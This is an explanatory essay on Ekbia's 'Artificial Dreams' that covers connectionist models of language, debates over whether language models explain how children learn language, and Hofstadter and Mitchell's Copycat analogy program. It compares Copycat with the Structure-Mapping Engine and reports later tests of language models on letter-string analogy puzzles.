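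In one of the chapter's figures, Ekbia distinguishes "two different meanings" of "semantic relation". The phrase can refer to how a word relates to other words or to how it relates to the thing it stands for, though this wording is not Ekbia's. LSA measures the first. It can put *car* next to *automobile* without any link to an actual car, and it tends to put *hot* close to *cold* because people write about both in the same passages. It also ignores word order, so it represents "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" identically. The score on the synonym test is real, but "Plato's problem" concerns meaning in both senses.

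Representing words as lists of numbers then became central to language technology. Nautilus' *Last Words Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, an essay from before today's language models, attributes more of the early gains to these lists than to the depth of the networks, and connects the lists to the connectionism of 1986. Instead of giving each word one fixed list, later models recompute its numbers from the surrounding words and their order, so *bank* has different numbers beside *river* and beside *loan*. This also handles the example of the dog and the man. People still disagree about whether a model whose only input is text has any relation to actual dogs, and models that also take in images have made the question harder to state.

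Two other models in Ekbia's chapter deal with hearing and speaking. In Stephen Grossberg's model of speech perception, incoming sounds and expectations from memory reinforce each other until they settle, so a later sound can change what a listener hears earlier in a word. Gary Dell and colleagues reproduced the naming errors of patients with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, by weakening the connections in a network of words and sounds or making its activity fade faster.

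### Whether language models explain how people learn language

Connectionism has succeeded as engineering far beyond what the models in Ekbia's chapter suggested. In 2008 language was still the "thwarting" topic. Neural networks now hold conversations, translate and write software, so the criticism that they work only on a toy vocabulary no longer applies. They do this without anyone supplying phonetic features or a decoder for turning triples back into words.

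*Parallel Distributed Processing* presented its networks as models of the mind, but the engineering no longer depends on the psychology. A company can sell a language model without claiming that children learn the way it does. According to *Philosophy of Cognitive Science* (2024), a paper on what deep learning means for that field, deep learning researchers increasingly borrow from cognitive science, "if not to build models, at least to evaluate them."

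Noam Chomsky and many other linguists held that children hear too little language, and too little of the right kind, to learn grammar from examples alone, and so must be born with much of it. People who think language models are evidence about how children learn language point out that the models learn grammar from examples without having any built in. The philosophy blog deontologistics, in *Computation and its Connotations*, accordingly holds that the success of neural networks has "increasingly discredited" Chomsky's paradigm.

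The usual reply is that developers train large models on far more text than any child hears. BabyLM was meant to meet this objection by limiting training text to at most 100 million words, and models trained within that limit do learn much of English grammar. But three-year-olds already speak in sentences, and they have probably heard far fewer than 100 million words.

Another reply dates from 1988, when Pinker and Prince complained that the past-tense network could learn rules found in no human language, such as forming the past tense by saying the verb backwards. A theory of how people learn language should explain why no language does this. Chomsky has similarly complained that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on distorted versions of English, some with shuffled words and some with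 grammatical markers placed by counting words. The models learned these less well than ordinary English. The strong form of the complaint is therefore false, but the models still differ from children, who in Chomsky's view could not learn an impossible language as a language at all.

The models are thus strong evidence against one argument for inborn grammar, which is that nothing could learn grammar from examples without it. They are much weaker as an account of how children learn language. To explain that, they would need to make the same errors as children for the same reasons, and the results on *-ity* and *-ness* show that even a fluent model can differ greatly from adult speakers on a small point of word formation.

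Public descriptions tended to skip this difference from the start. In 1993, five years after Pinker and Prince's critique, the Stanford University News Service wrote in *Neural networks stumble across same mistakes as children in learning language* that the network's learning "closely mimicked" that of children. In the same article, Rumelhart said that they had produced children's patterns of errors "just by training the network". A reader will naturally picture a small learner in the child's situation, and probably not a list of ten verbs followed by 410 more.

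Ekbia's recent writing on language models is mostly about this kind of talk. On his website, For a Better Future, he says that *Artificial Dreams* "remains relevant" because people are again contesting what AI is. Schuster and Ekbia (2025), in *Language in the Godless Age of AI*, distinguish ordinary, mathematical and sacred dimensions of language. In their account, seventeenth-century philosophers concentrated on the mathematical dimension while the sacred one stayed active in the background, and language models have now brought it into everyday conversation. They say people come to think of language as a technology and to hear technology as a language "through which a transcendent perfect intelligence may speak," and that each confusion feeds the other. They trace the quasi-religious tone of debates about AI to these confusions, and propose to ask how people give the words "mind" and "technology"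 their meanings in different kinds of talk.

This extends what Ekbia wrote in 2008 about AI as a way of talking, and it could well be right about some of the people who expect a superhuman intelligence to answer them. It doesn't settle whether a network learns plurals as a child does, because that takes experiments like the one with invented adjectives. It also faces a difficulty that Ekbia largely avoided in 2008 by choosing weak programs. A language model's abilities explain much of why it impresses people, so anyone who now wants to measure the Generalized Eliza Effect must first find out what the model can do.

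## Copycat and the modelling of analogy

Readers are less likely to overestimate a program if its world is small enough for them to check everything in it. Douglas Hofstadter, who supervised Ekbia at Indiana, chose such a world for Copycat, a program he began in 1983 and developed with Melanie Mitchell. Copycat deals only with short strings of letters. For example, if *abc* changes to *abd*, it has to work out how *ijk* would change "in the same way", a question to which almost everyone answers *ijl*.

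The aims behind the program are much larger. Ekbia (2008) explains in *Copycat*, the ninth chapter of *Artificial Dreams*, that Hofstadter believes analogies are at the core of human thought and creativity. In *A Review of Mental Leaps*, Hofstadter argues that the most important part of making an analogy is "gist extraction", the ability to see the essence of a situation, which he considers the key to all intelligence. *Frontiers in Collective Intelligence* (2021), a workshop report, gives an everyday example. We see at once that someone who holds a dog's leash while riding a skateboard is still "walking" the dog, even though the person is not walking. Mitchell said at the workshop that both this example and the letter puzzles depend on redescribing past events to fit a new context.

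Hofstadter and Mitchell (1995) argue in *The Copycat Project* that a microdomain, a tiny problem world, shows this ability more clearly than a realistic one would. They left out the shapes and sounds of letters, the words that letters spell, and facts such as that *t* comes eleven places after *i*, and kept only sameness and succession. They intend "successor of" as an idealized version of relations like "parent of" or "friend of", and a string like *abc* as an idealized family or neighborhood. This is a good reason to start small, but it leaves open whether something important was lost. Because *b* always follows *a*, for example, the microdomain has no equivalent of two people disagreeing about whether they are friends.

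### How Copycat works

Copycat keeps its permanent knowledge in the Slipnet, a network of about 60 concepts that includes the letters of the alphabet, *successor*, *predecessor*, *leftmost*, *rightmost*, *group* and *opposite*. The length of a link represents how far apart two concepts are. The shorter the link, the more easily the program can replace one concept with the other. Hofstadter and Mitchell call this replacement conceptual slippage.

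The links change length during a run. *Opposite* labels the link between *successor* and *predecessor* and the link between *left* and *right*. If the program finds a pair of opposites in the puzzle, *opposite* becomes active and all the links with that label shrink. Hofstadter and Mitchell also gave each concept a fixed "depth". Deep concepts such as *opposite* stay active longer and resist slippage more than shallow ones such as the letter *a*, because good analogies tend to keep the essence and let surface details change.

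The Workspace holds the letters of the current puzzle and the structures the program builds from them. The program bonds neighboring letters that are the same or adjacent in the alphabet, collects bonded letters into groups, and builds bridges between items in different strings that seem to play the same role.

Small pieces of code called codelets do this work. One codelet might check whether two neighboring letters match, and another might try to build a group, breaking up a rival group if necessary. The program keeps codelets in a pool and picks the next one at random, with urgent ones more likely to be picked. If it always ran the most urgent codelet, it would never explore an idea that looks weak at first.

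A number called the temperature controls how random these choices are. Suppose one letter in the Workspace deserves twice as much attention as another. At a medium temperature a codelet is twice as likely to choose it, at a high temperature only slightly more likely, and at a low temperature much more than twice as likely. The temperature falls as the structures in the Workspace fit together and rises if they break up, so the program explores widely at first and chooses less randomly once it has found a coherent view. Hofstadter and Mitchell realized later that the final temperature also gives a rough measure of how good the answer is by the program's own standards, with a lower temperature indicating a better answer.

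### Nine answers to one puzzle

Ekbia introduces Copycat with a slightly harder puzzle. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *iijjkk* change to? He lists nine answers the program gives. The explanations beside them in this report are reconstructions.

| Answer | What "the same way" would mean |
|---|---|
| iijjll | Replace the rightmost group by its successor |
| iijjkl | Replace the rightmost letter by its successor |
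| iijjdd | Replace the rightmost group by *d*'s |
| iijjkd | Replace the rightmost letter by *d* |
| iikjkk | Replace the third letter by its successor |
| iidjkk | Replace the third letter by *d* |
| iijjkk | Replace every *c* by *d* (there are none) |
| abd | Replace the whole string by *abd* |
| aabbdd | Replace the whole string by *abd*, with each letter doubled |

All nine follow some rule that fits the change from *abc* to *abd*. To reach *iijjll*, Copycat must first detect the doubled letters, which it tends to do early because it finds sameness faster than succession. It then groups them and builds a bridge from *c* to the group *kk*, since each is at the right end of its string. That bridge requires a slippage from *letter* to *group*, so the rule "replace the rightmost letter by its successor" becomes "replace the rightmost group by its successor", and *kk* becomes *ll*. If the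 program instead connects *c* to the last *k* alone, it answers *iijjkl*.

The programmers' group fargonauts, which has published a modern version of Copycat, shows sample output for the same puzzle with other letters, *ppqqrr*. In ten runs, the program answered *ppqqss* six times, with an average final temperature of 23.4, and *ppqqrs* four times, with an average of 37.3. It took about twice as long to reach *ppqqss* as *ppqqrs*. Ten runs are too few to measure how often each answer occurs, but the lower temperature for *ppqqss* is consistent with most people's preference for changing both letters.

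### Slippage in *xyz*

The puzzle *xyz* is harder because Copycat's alphabet stops at *z*, so *z* has no successor. The program can change *z* to *d* and answer *xyd*. A more interesting answer uses the fact that *abc* starts at the beginning of the alphabet and *xyz* finishes at the end. If the program builds a bridge from *a* to *z*, *first* slips to *last* and *leftmost* to *rightmost*. Both pairs are opposites, so *opposite* becomes active and the link between *successor* and *predecessor* shrinks. If *successor* also slips to *predecessor*, the rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter by its predecessor", *x* changes to *w*, and the answer is *wyz*.

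Hofstadter and Mitchell wanted Copycat to find such answers in a psychologically realistic way, and psychologists have compared it with people. *Competing Models of Analogy* (Burns and Holyoak 1994) cites Mitchell's 1993 report that Copycat's most common answer to *xyz* was *xyd*, followed by *wyz*. People often want to treat the alphabet as a circle and answer *xya*. When Bruce Burns ruled that out, they gave *wyz* most often. Copycat matched people better on *kji*, where its three most common answers over a thousand runs, *kjh*, *kjj* and *lji*, were also the three that college students gave most. These comparisons provide evidence about people of a kind that Hammond did not offer for Chef, but they cover only a few puzzles, and the one on *xyz* partly counts against Copycat.

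### Metacat, Letter Spirit and Aaron

Copycat starts every run in the same state, with no record of earlier answers, and it can't explain why *wyz* is a different sort of answer from *xyd*. In his doctoral work, James Marshall extended it into Metacat (Marshall 1999), which keeps a record of what it does, stores its answers and compares them by the themes behind them, such as *opposite*. Letter Spirit, another program from Hofstadter's group, starts from a few letters drawn on a grid and tries to produce the rest of the alphabet in the same style while keeping each letter recognizable.

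Ekbia studies these beside Aaron, a program that draws and paints, because the chapter is about creativity as well as analogy. Harold Cohen, who wrote Aaron, was already a well-known painter and represented the United Kingdom at the Venice Biennale in 1966, as Discover's *Artificial Genius* recounts. He programmed it with rules he had worked out for composing pictures. The comparison is useful because the two programs impress us so differently. Copycat's *iijjll* has little visual appeal, but a viewer can easily credit Aaron with knowing the things it paints, as the Generalized Eliza Effect would lead one to expect. In a caption about the first "meaningful" objects in Aaron's paintings, Ekbia puts that word in quotation marks.

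### The dispute over ready-made descriptions

Copycat's main rival was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), based on Dedre Gentner's theory of analogy. SME takes written descriptions of two situations and looks for the best match between their parts. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, set out its main constraints. Each item may match at most one item in the other description, two relations may match only if the things they relate also match, and a connected system of relations counts for more than isolated ones. For example, if a difference in pressure makes water flow in one description and a difference in temperature makes heat flow in the other, SME can match pressure with temperature and water with heat. It can then carry over a further fact from one description to the other.

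In 1992 David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected that the programmer has already done the hard part by choosing which facts to include and how to write them. They predicted that work with such ready-made descriptions would "prove to be a dead end", which Forbus, Gentner and colleagues quote in their reply. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter argued that people construct a description and find an analogy at the same time, and that each affects the other. Copycat does this with *iijjkk*, grouping the letters while it compares the strings.

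Forbus, Gentner and colleagues replied in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998) that Copycat depends just as much on its programmers. Hofstadter and Mitchell chose its concepts, their depths and the links between them, all of which apply only to strings of letters. SME can compare anything that somebody can describe for it, and Forbus and colleagues argued that its matching process captures important parts of how people make analogies.

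Both objections are sound. Copycat builds a new description of each puzzle, but only from concepts it already has. SME works in any domain but needs somebody to supply the descriptions. The objection to Copycat outlasted the debate. At the 2021 workshop, somebody asked Mitchell whether a program could learn the concept network, and she suggested a possible method but said it needed further work.

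Burns and Holyoak tried to compare the approaches directly by giving Copycat's puzzles to ACME, another program that matches descriptions. They limited ACME to knowledge that Copycat also has. For *kji* it built a network of 421 units and 4,463 links and settled on *kjh*, the most common answer. It also produced *kjl*, which people sometimes give but Copycat had never been reported to give. This undermines the claim that matching programs must be rigid. But to get most of the other answers, Burns and Holyoak had to either specify which concepts ACME should match or remove part of the description. These runs showed that the answers were consistent with ACME's method, but Copycat found its own answers without such help.

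### Whether Ekbia is fair to Copycat

Ekbia's summary of the chapter is restrained. He writes that Copycat "is believed to have some degree of creativity, albeit a minute one", and he attributes to Hofstadter the belief that analogy is central to thought. He calls the project a "romantic dream", which is not dismissive, given what he means by a dream.

Ekbia is close to Hofstadter. He dedicates the book "To Doug and Mahin, for nurturing my dreams" (Mahin is his wife), and in the preface he credits Hofstadter with teaching him to be skeptical of unfounded claims. He also thanks James Marshall, John Rehling and Harry Foundalis, who worked on Metacat, Letter Spirit and Phaeaco, programs that the chapter covers or names. Readers can allow for these debts because Ekbia discloses them, but there is still a risk of bias.

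The risk extends to Ekbia's standards. In a 1995 essay, Hofstadter had already used the Eliza effect to criticize SME and ACME, and argued that a program can't make an analogy about water unless it knows, for example, that water is liquid and wet. He wrote that his own group's domains were too stripped-down for grandiose claims, though this made the group's achievements look nearly trivial. Ekbia's preference for modest projects whose claims match their performance is very similar, and it favors the kind of program that Hofstadter, his teacher, built.

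Ekbia could also easily have added a row for analogy to his table of slogans. Hofstadter's remark that gist extraction is the key to all intelligence would serve as the "nothing but" slogan, and the prediction of a dead end comes close to a "nothing to do with" slogan. Hofstadter's group could look like the revolutionaries whom Ekbia describes elsewhere. Swaine (1995), reviewing the group's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies* for a programmers' magazine, wrote that it proposed to change the direction of AI research fundamentally.

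In Ekbia's defense, he states that he does not mean to promote some approaches and debunk others. His standard also has support from outside the group. He cites a 1976 paper by Drew McDermott, written seven years before Hofstadter began Copycat, on how psychological language makes the gaps in AI look smaller than they are.

A better test is to apply the standard to Copycat as strictly as to the other programs. The argument here does not rely on Ekbia's own words. Renaming the tokens in the imaginary shuttle program hid what they were about. But if someone renamed *successor* in Copycat, a reader could work out from the links between letters that it meant "next in order", and the puzzles need little more than that. Copycat's words are therefore much closer to what the program does than the shuttle program's are.

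Some descriptions of Copycat contain words for feelings. Hofstadter and Mitchell call an object in the Workspace "unhappy" when it has few connections to other objects, and Ekbia writes in a caption that Copycat "evaluates its satisfaction" with temperature. Both words stand for simple measures that the authors explain, so they do little harm. Hofstadter and Mitchell's claim that the project simulates "the very crux of human cognition" is harder to justify. They have shown that a program can adapt about 60 built-in concepts to strings of letters, but solving more letter puzzles can't show that people use the same process to recognize a friendship or a neighborhood.

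### Language models on letter strings

Language models need neither a hand-built Slipnet nor hand-written descriptions. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave Copycat-style puzzles to the language model GPT-3. The puzzles used six kinds of change, including extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order. The researchers made some puzzles harder by doubling the letters in the second string, reversing it, or switching to numbers. GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 students on most types of puzzle, and Webb and his colleagues concluded that it had acquired an ability to reason by analogy.

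Critics suspected that GPT-3 relied on the familiar alphabet. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced letters with symbols, and gave the new order with each puzzle. They tested 263 people and three models. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with the altered ones. The models could usually give the next letter in a new alphabet, so they could generally follow the new order.

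The best models have since overcome those failures with unfamiliar alphabets. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) tested five newer models on a fully scrambled alphabet, with 600 puzzles using neighboring letters and 600 using letters two places apart. GPT-5.4 got 99.17% of the first set and 97.33% of the second right, and Kimi-K3 got 90.50% and 85.33%. People in an earlier study got 51.5% right on the wider spacing, and only one of the five models, GLM-5.3, did worse than that, with 29.50%.

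In these tests, unlike in Hofstadter's puzzles, Webb and colleagues decided which answer was correct, and later researchers mostly kept their scoring. Copycat gives a range of answers, and its makers cared about which ones it favoured and why. Long and colleagues also left out doubled letters and reversed strings, where *letter* has to slip to *group* or *successor* to *predecessor*. Their results show that a model can infer a rule and apply it in a new order, but they reveal little about slippage. Comparing a model with people on *xyz* would require knowing how often each gives *xyd* and *wyz*, and which answers each rates higher.

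Even the early results cast doubt on one of Hofstadter and Mitchell's arguments. They held that slippage requires a jump from the core of one concept to the core of another, and that connectionist networks have no counterpart because their concepts lack explicit cores. GPT-3 was not built with such cores, yet it did well on many of the altered puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. A network can evidently reach the answers that slippage produces, although it may use a different process. Donvito and Lieto compare language models to airplanes, which don't explain how birds fly because they fly by other means.

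Some researchers have looked inside smaller models to see how they do it. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1 70B had no single internal pattern for "next" shared across letter strings and other tasks, whereas the Slipnet uses one *successor* node for every puzzle. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes a three-stage circuit that handles both letter strings and simple patterns of repeated items. Some of the most important components were the same in both tasks, but the first stage used different ones.

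Such findings bear on Hofstadter's thesis more directly than a score does. Copycat can only solve letter puzzles, while GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs when it was failing on scrambled alphabets. Skill at these puzzles is therefore a poor measure of general intelligence. Hofstadter can reply that GPT-4 used analogy to write the essays too, but if every use of a concept is an analogy, no failure on a puzzle could be evidence against his thesis. The thesis would be easier to test if it predicted that the same mechanisms underlie work with letter strings, metaphors and everyday recognition. Researchers could then disable the shared components in a model and see whether all three abilities suffer.
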